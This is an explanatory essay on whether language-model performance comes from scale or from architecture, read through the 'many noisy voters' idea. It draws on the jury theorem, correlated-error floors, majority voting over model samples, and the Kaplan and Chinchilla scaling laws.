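# Scale, Architecture and the "Many Noisy Voters" Account of Language-Model Performance

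## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) reported in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the layers of a large language model work more like a committee of similar members taking a vote than like a chain of specialists. They found that most layers make small, similar adjustments and concluded that the layers' errors partly cancel, as errors do when someone averages many noisy measurements.

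Their result makes precise an older, looser idea about why large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, perform as well as they do. This idea, the voting account, is that a model performs well because it combines many similar, error-prone contributions whose errors cancel. On this account, performance depends mostly on scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training data and computation. It depends little on architecture, meaning which operations the network performs and how they connect.

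Averaging over more contributors shrinks independent error, which differs from one contributor to the next, but not shared error, which all of them have in common. The distinction matters in practice because someone who asks a model about a rare disease needs to know which kind of error the answer is likely to contain.

### How a language model produces a word

Developers train a language model to predict how a text continues. A training program gives the model the start of a passage and compares its prediction with the word that came next. (Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" is close enough here.) The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model puts most of the probability on "Seattle".

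The error on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next word. It is 0 if the model gave that word 100%, about 0.69 for 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Loss is the average of this error over many words, and training gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Loss never reaches zero because many sentences could continue in more than one way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or computation. After this first stage, developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and, more recently, on problems whose answers a program can check.

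Inside, the network turns each word into a list of numbers, its state, and passes that state through a series of layers. A layer is one processing step. It takes the current state, draws in information from earlier words, computes an update and adds the update to the state. If *h* is the state and Δ the update, layer number *l* does this:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Δₗ

After the last layer, the network converts the state into probabilities for the next word. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of values per word in the state that each layer passes on. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), extra width gives each layer more capacity to represent things, while extra depth adds successive steps. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of parameters, while doubling the width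 roughly quadruples it.

The plus sign in that formula is what makes talk of voting possible at all. Written out for a whole network of *L* layers, the final state is

*h*_L = *h*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L

which looks like a tally, with one entry per layer. But the network computes Δ₂ from a state that already contains Δ₁, and Δ₃ from a state that contains both. The same wiring therefore also allows a chain, in which a late layer works on what an early layer produced. Nobody can tell from the design alone which of the two a trained model has ended up with, and researchers have had to measure it.

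Each forward pass produces probabilities for the next word. The software picks one word, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so everything the model has written becomes input for what comes next. The number of successive steps within a single pass cannot exceed the network's depth, but each written word adds another pass. In a chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write intermediate text before its answer, and later steps can draw on earlier ones. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel describes a model working on a maths problem that tries one approach, writes that it is wrong, and starts again with another.

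In a third arrangement, software around the model collects many answers and runs them through a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, which separates right answers from wrong ones without relying on agreement among them. The voting account could be true of a single forward pass but false of a long chain of thought or of a system with a verifier.

### Three claims in one

People who say that language models are "just scale" tend to make three claims at once. The size claim is that size explains performance better than design does. The averaging claim is that added size helps because it adds redundant parts whose errors cancel. The no-reasoning claim is that the resulting system does not reason.

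Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If a large network beats a small one of the same design because it can hold more facts, or a procedure that would not fit in the small one, then the size claim is true and the averaging claim is false. A giant look-up table, for example, would not reason, but it would not average anything either.

The committee result is further reason to keep the claims separate. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form groups with different jobs, so that members of a group average among themselves and the next group works on the result. Such a network would still work in stages, with a committee at each one, which leaves room for reasoning. They also suspect that the averaging comes partly from a design choice, adding every layer's output to a running state, and that a different architecture might use its layers more efficiently. So evidence for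 the averaging claim does not show that design is unimportant and, if they are right, it suggests if anything that design matters.

The no-reasoning claim can't be tested without a definition of reasoning. A workable one is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps on which the conclusion depends. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer and then fills in some working has not reasoned in this sense, because changing a line of the working would not change the answer. The definition doesn't require consciousness or any likeness to human thought, and it covers both steps that a model writes out and steps inside a single forward pass.

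### Four kinds of voter

Writers who compare a model to a crowd mean different things by "crowd". For Liu and colleagues, the voters are parts of one network, and their votes are added together during a forward pass.

Others take the voters to be the people who wrote the training text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. It is less obvious that these writers' errors cancel. Training fits a model to the distribution of text in the collection, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi stresses in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), and the collection includes the mistakes. The blogger nostalgebraist made the same point about GPT-3 in *larger language models may disappoint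 you* (nost, 2021), writing that much of the model's job is to work out which mistakes the current writer would make and reproduce them. Suppose 70% of writers give the right date for a battle, 30% give a wrong one, and nothing in the context tells the two groups apart. A perfectly trained model then assigns the wrong date a probability of 30%. The error disappears only if someone takes the most probable answer.

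A majority vote can also combine repeated samples from one model. The software usually draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers, and the vote selects the most common one. But all the samples come from the same parameters, so a falsehood that training has fixed in those parameters will tend to appear in most of the samples. A majority vote can also combine answers from different models, which have separate parameters but have often been trained on much the same text.

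### Who holds the view and who rejects it

The best-known defence of the size claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton wrote that seventy years of AI research showed that general methods which exploit computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The essay does not mention language models, which were then small and little known, or discuss averaging.

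Readers of Sutton's essay connected it to larger models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's note, says the whole AI industry is now founded on the idea that a bigger model with more computation will simply get better, but warns that things are not quite so easy. Sutton himself may not agree with the connection. When Patel asked him in 2025 whether language models are an instance of the bitter lesson, he called it an interesting question. He said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

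Nostalgebraist's essay comes closest to the averaging claim. He wrote it in July 2021 and posted it that November, when he said he no longer fully endorsed it. He argued that scaling up GPT-2, GPT-3 and their contemporaries mostly "de-noises" abilities that the small models already show. Their strengths become more reliable and easier to draw out, but nothing fundamentally new appears. He noted that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did about as well on most benchmark tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. He had also read tens of thousands of samples and found that the larger models lapsed into nonsense later, but just as badly. For example, a GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore killed and then sitting in the hospital wing.

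"De-noising" describes a model's output. It fits the averaging claim well, but a model could also make fewer random slips because it had learned a better procedure, so the observation does not establish the mechanism. The essay also forecast that larger models would not be smart in any way GPT-3 was not, and that forecast has held up poorly. Before posting, nost added a note about early results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. By 2025 Patel could point to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by models trained with reinforcement learning on top of text prediction.

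Writing in *Science*, Farrell and colleagues, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, argue that the debate about machine intelligence is misframed. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what other people know. A market price condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number, and a model does something comparable with text. They argue that more scale will not turn a model into an intelligent agent, and that its success depends less on the algorithm than on the libraries, the Web and the human labour behind it. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and warned that training for good average performance gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, which matters for specialised questions.

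Writing alone, Shalizi says more bluntly that these models "aren't reasoning systems", but he leaves open whether any design would do at this size. He suspects that neural networks may just be the first thing anyone tried that worked. He would like to see someone give the same resources to quite different methods of learning from text, including one derived from file compression. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that any design would do is a guess.

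In the post *Against LLM Reductionism*, Grunewald (March 2023) objects to describing language models as "just pattern matching". He grants that they match patterns and that their output depends heavily on text from the internet. But he argues that the phrase implies further conclusions that nobody has shown, such as that a model can only memorise, or that it cannot handle anything unlike its training data. Training rewards predicting the next word, but the trained network may still contain more than word statistics. Evolution, similarly, rewarded reproduction but produced creatures with many other drives. His firmest evidence came from very small networks, including one that had learned a general method for a type of addition, and he conceded that there was less evidence from inside large models. He does not dispute the claim about size, and remarks that models gained new abilities while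 their architecture stayed essentially the same.

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position. "Stochastic parrot" is a critics' name for a system that only strings together likely words. As a counterexample to the parrot view, they give the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text is 11, but models answer 12, having picked up from the examples that this kind of addition adds one more. They call this context-directed extrapolation, meaning that the model extends regularities from its training data and the prompt determines which ones. They argue that this ability goes well beyond parroting, falls short of advanced human reasoning and will not grow without limit as training grows.

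Much depends on how the three authors define advanced reasoning. They borrow a scale from educational research that runs from remembering through understanding and applying to creating, and they place language models no higher than understanding. A student who can say whether a familiar word is a verb has reached that level. In their view, a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unknown language has reached the level of applying. That test is stricter than requiring dependence on intermediate steps, so a model could fail it and still reason in the plainer sense. The test results they cite against advanced reasoning are also old, with GPT-4 as the best performer on the planning puzzles.

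## When averaging many error-prone judgments works

The voting account depends on errors cancelling out. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a result, now called the jury theorem, that gives conditions under which this happens. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors must be independent, so that knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

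For an odd number *n* of voters, the chance of a right majority is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose those *k* from the *n* voters. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

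Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose two voters join a group of odd size. They can change the result only if the two sides stood one vote apart. If the right answer led by one vote, both newcomers have to be wrong to overturn it. If it trailed by one, both have to be right to rescue it. Writing *n* as 2*m* + 1, the net gain from the two newcomers is

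C(*n*, *m*) × *p*ᵐ⁺¹ × (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁺¹ × (2*p* − 1)

Only the last factor can change sign. It is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when *p* is below.

With more than two options, the right answer can win with much less than half the votes, because it only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which an answer that appears in 20% of samples wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. Errors therefore harm a vote more when they concentrate on one wrong answer than when they are spread across many.

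### Votes and averages

A vote picks one answer from a list, while an average combines numbers, such as guesses at the weight of an ox, so every guess affects the result. If the guesses are independent and right on average, their mean approaches the true weight as the crowd grows. Being right on average is the harder condition to meet. If guesses average 50 kilograms too high, the mean of a million of them will still be about 50 kilograms too high. Voting tolerates more error because the right answer only needs to get more votes than any other, as it did in the example of the misdated battle.

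Language models can involve both averaging and voting. The sum of the layers' updates behaves like an average if the size of each update is inversely proportional to the number of layers. Sampling many answers and choosing the most common one is a vote.

How far an average improves depends on how the errors are related. Suppose *N* people estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance σ², the average squared distance from its own expected value, and every pair of estimates has correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average is the sum divided by *N*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *N*². The variance of the sum contains *N* terms of σ², one per estimate, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one per ordered pair. So

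Var(average) = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ²] / *N*² = σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between models, contains the same derivation and adds that *r* can stand for the average correlation when correlations differ between pairs.

With *r* = 0, averaging ten voters cuts the variance to 0.10 of a single voter's. With *r* = 0.3, ten voters cut it only to 0.37 and a thousand to about 0.30, and adding more voters cannot bring it below 0.30.

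This floor is shared error. We can split each person's error into a common part, the same for everybody, with variance *r*σ², and a private part with variance (1 − *r*)σ², so that every pair of errors correlates at exactly *r*. Averaging divides the variance of the private parts by *N* but leaves the common part unchanged, because it is the same in every judgment. Similarly, averaging the readings of ten thermometers on one sunny wall reduces the effect of their individual errors, but not the error from the sun warming all ten.

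The formula omits constant bias, as when every thermometer of one make reads two degrees high, because variance measures only spread around the expected value. Such a bias adds its square to the average squared error whatever *N* is, so the formula understates that error.

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the result as an effective number of independent voters. The average of *N* voters with correlation *r* varies as much as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent voters, a number that never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. At 0.3, no number of voters is equivalent to more than three and a third. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a real panel of nine model judges is equivalent to about two independent ones.

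The formula also implies that two committees' averages are more strongly correlated than two individual members' judgments. If members' errors correlate at *r* = 0.3, the averages of two separate committees of ten from the same population correlate at 0.30/0.37, or 0.81. For committees of a thousand, the correlation is above 0.99. Averaging removes most of the members' private errors but leaves the error they share, so a second committee adds little.

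Majority votes have a floor of their own. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat each voter's judgment as a score with a shared part and a private part, and write ρ for the correlation between two voters' scores. (It is a correlation between hidden scores, so it is not the same number as *r*.) As the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches

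Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the error falls from 20% to about 6% if ρ is 0.3. At 0.6, roughly what Li and Hai measured between open models from different families, it falls only to 14%. The voters in the first example, right 60% of the time, fare worse. If they were independent, 101 of them would be right 98% of the time. With ρ at 0.3, an infinite number of them would be right 68% of the time.

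### Why an average score misleads

A test score is an average over questions, so a voter who scores 51% may have a higher *p* on some questions than on others. Suppose a test offers two answers per question, and each voter is right 60% of the time on 40% of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Each voter's expected score is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%, which is better than chance. But the jury theorem applies to each question separately, and on the harder questions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

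| Voters | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 51% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 52% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 49% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | under 1% | 40% |

A very large vote scores 40%, well below a single voter, but a test that stopped at eleven voters would suggest that voting helps. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) contains a theorem on when accuracy rises and then falls in this way for mixtures of easy and hard questions.

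Yi Liu (2026) gives the general rule in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. With two answer options, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches, as votes are added, the share of questions on which a single voter is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which the voter is right exactly half the time. So knowing that a single voter averages 51% hardly narrows down how accurate the vote will be. If the voter has a 51% chance of being right on every question, the vote's accuracy approaches 100%, but if the voter is always right on 51% of the questions and always wrong on the others, it stays at 51%.

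Low correlation between voters does not guarantee a correct majority either. In the table's example, the voters are independent on each question. Across the whole test, their successes correlate slightly because they find the same questions hard, but the correlation is only about 0.02, which looks almost harmless in the variance formula. As voters are added, the share of correct votes on each question settles very close to a fixed value, but on most questions that value is just below one half, so the majority is wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the broader point that different patterns of dependence with the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majorities.

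Real models show the same split. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports on two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, answering 198 hard science problems. Majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama, but a few large gains raised the average score from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B judged nine times whether coding work met each criterion on a list. It was right more often than not on about 80% of the criteria, and using seven votes raised its accuracy on those to 99.6%. On the other 20%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed, because the same nine runs were used to sort the criteria into the two groups. The size of the second group is more informative,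 because it is the share of criteria on which more votes made a wrong verdict more likely.

### How much dependence a crowd can survive

The theorem does not require voters to be strictly independent. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved a version that covers votes, averages and many other voting rules. It has three conditions. Each voter's expected vote must point to the truth. The average variance of the votes must grow more slowly than the group, if it grows at all. And the average covariance between voters' errors (a measure of how much the errors vary together) must shrink to zero as the group grows. The probability that the group gets the right answer, or comes as close to it as you like, then approaches 100% as the group grows.

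The last condition permits strong local correlation. If a thousand people belong to a hundred families of ten, and errors correlate at 0.9 between relatives but not at all between strangers, the average correlation is only about 0.008 because most pairs are strangers. The average of their judgments is then about as accurate as that of 110 independent people, and adding more families keeps improving it. Pivato shows that the same holds in social networks where people's errors correlate only with their neighbours', provided the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. Negative correlation is better still, since one voter's overestimate then tends to offset another's underestimate.

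Unlike the correlation within families, the correlation caused by a source that everybody relies on doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. Pivato cites an earlier result by Dietrich and List that if all voters draw on the same few unreliable sources, even a huge electorate is no more reliable than those sources. The parts of a language model learn from one body of text under one training procedure, so their situation looks more like that of voters with a common source than that of the families. That is a reason to expect an error floor, though it doesn't tell us how high.

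The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the idea of an infallible infinite crowd "untenable". Its argument starts from the common causes of jurors' errors. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but they have still heard the same witnesses and perhaps sat in the same hot room, so their errors correlate. A theorist can restore independence by holding these common causes fixed, because the errors jurors still make given that particular evidence and room may well be unrelated.

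But holding the evidence fixed undermines the other condition, that jurors do better than chance. In some cases an honest-seeming witness is lying, and in those cases the typical juror is wrong more often than right. People are plausibly better than chance across all trials, but not in every kind of trial, so each condition is believable but not both at once. A weaker theorem still holds, in which bigger groups do better provided that favourable circumstances are more common than equally misleading ones. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. Liu derived the same expression for repeated calls to a model, with questions in place of circumstances. In some cases the available evidence doesn't settle the matter, and no way of counting votes will settle it either.

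The entry allows one possible exception, a group whose members each gather new evidence, such as several doctors who run separate tests for a virus. Even then, something in the patient's body might spoil every test. Sampling the same language model a second time adds no new evidence, but running a program the model wrote does.

### When agreement is evidence

If advisers are independent and equally accurate, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the majority is right depends only on the advisers' accuracy and the margin of the vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before they vote, their majority has a 94% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, the chance is 84.5%, the same as when two advisers agree. By the same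 rule, a 51–50 majority among 101 advisers is no more likely to be right than a single adviser.

Disagreement among advisers need not mean that anything has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. It would therefore be suspicious if such a panel never disagreed.

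*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous agreement among many witnesses can be weaker evidence than unanimous agreement among a few. In its police line-up example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is badly run, in which case every witness picks the suspect with probability 90%, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, guilt is about 94% likely if three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only about 59% likely if ten do. Ten witnesses are so unlikely to all pick the suspect in a well-run line-up that a badly run one becomes the better explanation. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

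The exact figures assume that a fault affects every witness alike and makes their identifications uninformative about guilt. If a faulty line-up still carried a little information, confidence would eventually rise again as witnesses were added. But even a small chance of shared failure is enough to change how unanimity should be interpreted, and models trained on overlapping text have at least a small chance of failing together.

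### Predictions that evidence can test

If the voting account is right about language models, four things should follow.

1. The parts should be roughly interchangeable. Removing one of fifty equal, independent voters raises the variance of their average by about 2%, so deleting or swapping a typical layer should do slight damage, and the damage should build up gradually as more layers go. In a chain of specialists, the loss of one link can ruin everything after it.

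2. Loss should fall as one over the number of parts, down to some floor. Near its lowest point, loss rises with the square of the error, and the squared error of an average of *N* independent contributions shrinks as 1/*N*. Doubling the number of parts should therefore halve the part of the loss that they are responsible for. Liu and colleagues point out that if the layers' errors all lean the same way, adding layers need not reduce the loss at all. A faster fall would suggest layers that build on or correct one another. A match with 1/*N* is weaker evidence than it looks, since Liu and colleagues also obtained that rate from small networks that were learning a smooth step-by-step process and had not finished training.

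3. Scale should remove independent error and leave shared error. Larger models should make fewer random slips, while misconceptions common in the training text persist. If different models share those misconceptions, then the mistakes of large models should also resemble one another more than the mistakes of small ones do, as with the two committees.

4. Agreement should signal truth only where errors are independent. Where they are not, panels should split less often than independence predicts, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, and they should be unanimously wrong more often.

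## Comparing trained models: how much came from size and how much from design

Researchers can test the size claim without looking inside a network. They train many models that differ in size, data or design, or collect existing ones, and fit a formula that predicts loss or test scores from those differences. Design mattered little within that range if one formula based on size and data fits every design, but it mattered if each design needs its own formula.

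Researchers can make cleaner comparisons by training the models themselves, because they can change one feature and hold the rest constant, but the cost keeps most such experiments small. Surveys of published models cover bigger systems and longer periods, but size, data and design all changed together in those models. Both methods measure computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOPs, so the same amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot.

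### How loss depends on size and data

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a network whose layers use an operation called attention to fetch information directly from earlier words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as size grew, by about 5% with each doubling of the parameters.

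"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also compared networks with roughly the same number of parameters but different depths and widths. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, fell clearly off the trend. If doubling the number of parameters lowers loss by only 5%, closing a 3% gap takes nearly 50% more parameters, so this result is not strong evidence that design hardly matters. The comparison also included only transformers, so it tested their proportions and provides little evidence about the choice of operations.

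Kaplan and colleagues remarked that depth would matter little if deep transformers behaved like ensembles of shallower ones, which is an early form of the voting account. But finding that depth matters little doesn't establish that they behave this way, because the same result would follow if one wide layer could do the work of several narrow ones in sequence.

Their practical advice was to spend a growing budget mostly on size: with ten times the computation, train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and fitted this formula:

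*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. (One of the original team's lead authors has since explained that their fitting program stopped too early.) The corrected version is

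*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2,085/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

We can apply the formula to Gopher and the smaller Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice. The two models used about the same amount of computation. For Gopher, 280 billion raised to the power 0.3478 is about 9,580, and dividing 482 by that gives a penalty of 0.050. We calculate the other penalties the same way.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
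|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, *E* | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla loses a little performance from being smaller and gains much more from being trained on more text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Both networks have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. The better model therefore had the same number of voting layers and a quarter of the parameters, so the claim about size is only defensible if "size" includes the amount of training text.

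The floor, *E*, measures how unpredictable the text is, not whether it is true. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the writers' mistake in the example of the misdated battle. More parameters and more text of the same kind can therefore push both penalties towards zero without correcting a widespread misconception.

According to the corrected fit, a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train smaller models far past that ratio because they are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate that frontier models are trained up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum.

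Researchers have also revised the formula itself, which treats the two penalties as independent and adds them. *Skaling* (2026) lets size and data interact. Fitted to low-compute training runs, its formula predicted high-compute ones with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the error of the Chinchilla form. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extensions for text that a model sees more than once, since repeated text adds less than new text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the simpler procedure that many teams prefer, which fits a parabola to find the best model size at each compute budget.

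### Designs that scale differently

All those fits describe one family of networks. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including some without attention, in more than 100 models of 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The designs improved at different rates as they grew. The standard transformer gained most from added size, though it was not always the best at a given size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored 66.2 among small models, compared with 65.3 for the standard transformer. At the largest size, the Evolved Transformer scored 78.3 and the standard transformer 81.5.

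Some designs scaled poorly. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that takes less computation. More than tripling its parameters lowered its loss from 2.23 to 2.16, while the same enlargement lowered the standard transformer's loss from 1.75 to 1.61. In ALBERT, all layers share one set of parameters. When Tay and colleagues enlarged it, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, fell from 77.1 to 27.3. They suspect this is partly because their version shared parameters even more widely than usual.

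ALBERT is an extreme case of a general problem: loss is not the same thing as ability. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens its internal copy of the text as it goes, needed 2.9 billion parameters to reach a loss of 1.61. A standard transformer with 738 million reached the same loss. On SuperGLUE the Funnel model scored 68.0 and the standard one 78.3. The two predicted text equally well and differed by ten points on questions about it, so someone who compared designs by loss alone would have missed the difference that users care about. (All the models trained for the same number of steps, which need not suit every design equally, so the exact gaps deserve less weight than the fact that they exist.)

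### How much of the field's progress came from better methods

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much of a decade of progress came from scale and how much from better methods. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. In their version, a given number of parameters or tokens counts for more each year, and they use the yearly increase to measure the improvement in methods.

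Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it would have fallen 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The computation actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to that growth. They estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, though the interval runs from 3 to 46.

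These figures depend on many assumptions. No two models in the data differ in efficiency by anywhere near 22,000 times. The method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, and it treats all laboratories as equally skilled in any given year. Ho has since discussed the method's problems in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, including a criticism that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year. But he finds it odd that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have such similar algorithms, when his best guess of a tenfold gain per year would make the later one a million times more efficient. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more at larger scale.

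The evidence for that handful comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They trained the old designs again instead of relying on published results. Their baseline was the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They also took a modern transformer and undid its improvements one by one, such as how it marks word positions and how it keeps internal values in a stable range.

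Most of these improvements saved less than half the computation, and they overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Reverting four of the later improvements together barely changed the rate at which the transformer improved with computation.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target loss fell. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2023 compute budgets, giving a saving of 352 times. Switching from Kaplan's advice on balancing model size and data to Chinchilla's multiplies the saving by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the move to transformers and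 the rebalancing account for 88% of the total.

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Far fewer people have worked on scaling LSTMs than transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more robust than the number, since it held when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in slopes by 25%.

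The divergence also has a plausible explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs predict words near the start of a passage as well as transformers do but fall behind on later ones. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a summary, whereas attention can go back to the original words. In the voting account, this looks like shared error, because every part of the LSTM depends on the same summary and adding parts doesn't restore the lost detail. If so, the change of design removed an error that averaging would have left in place.

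### Why the credit does not divide cleanly

An advantage that grows with scale makes the question "how much was size and how much was design?" ambiguous. The losses that Tay and colleagues measured show why:

| | About 220 million parameters | About 740 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | 2.23 | 2.16 |
| Standard transformer | 1.75 | 1.61 |

Going from the small Performer to the large transformer lowers loss by 0.62. If we enlarge the Performer first and then change its design, size accounts for 0.07 of the reduction and design for 0.55. If we change the design first, design accounts for 0.48 and size for 0.14. The contribution of size doubles in the second ordering because 0.07 of the reduction appears only when we make both changes, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

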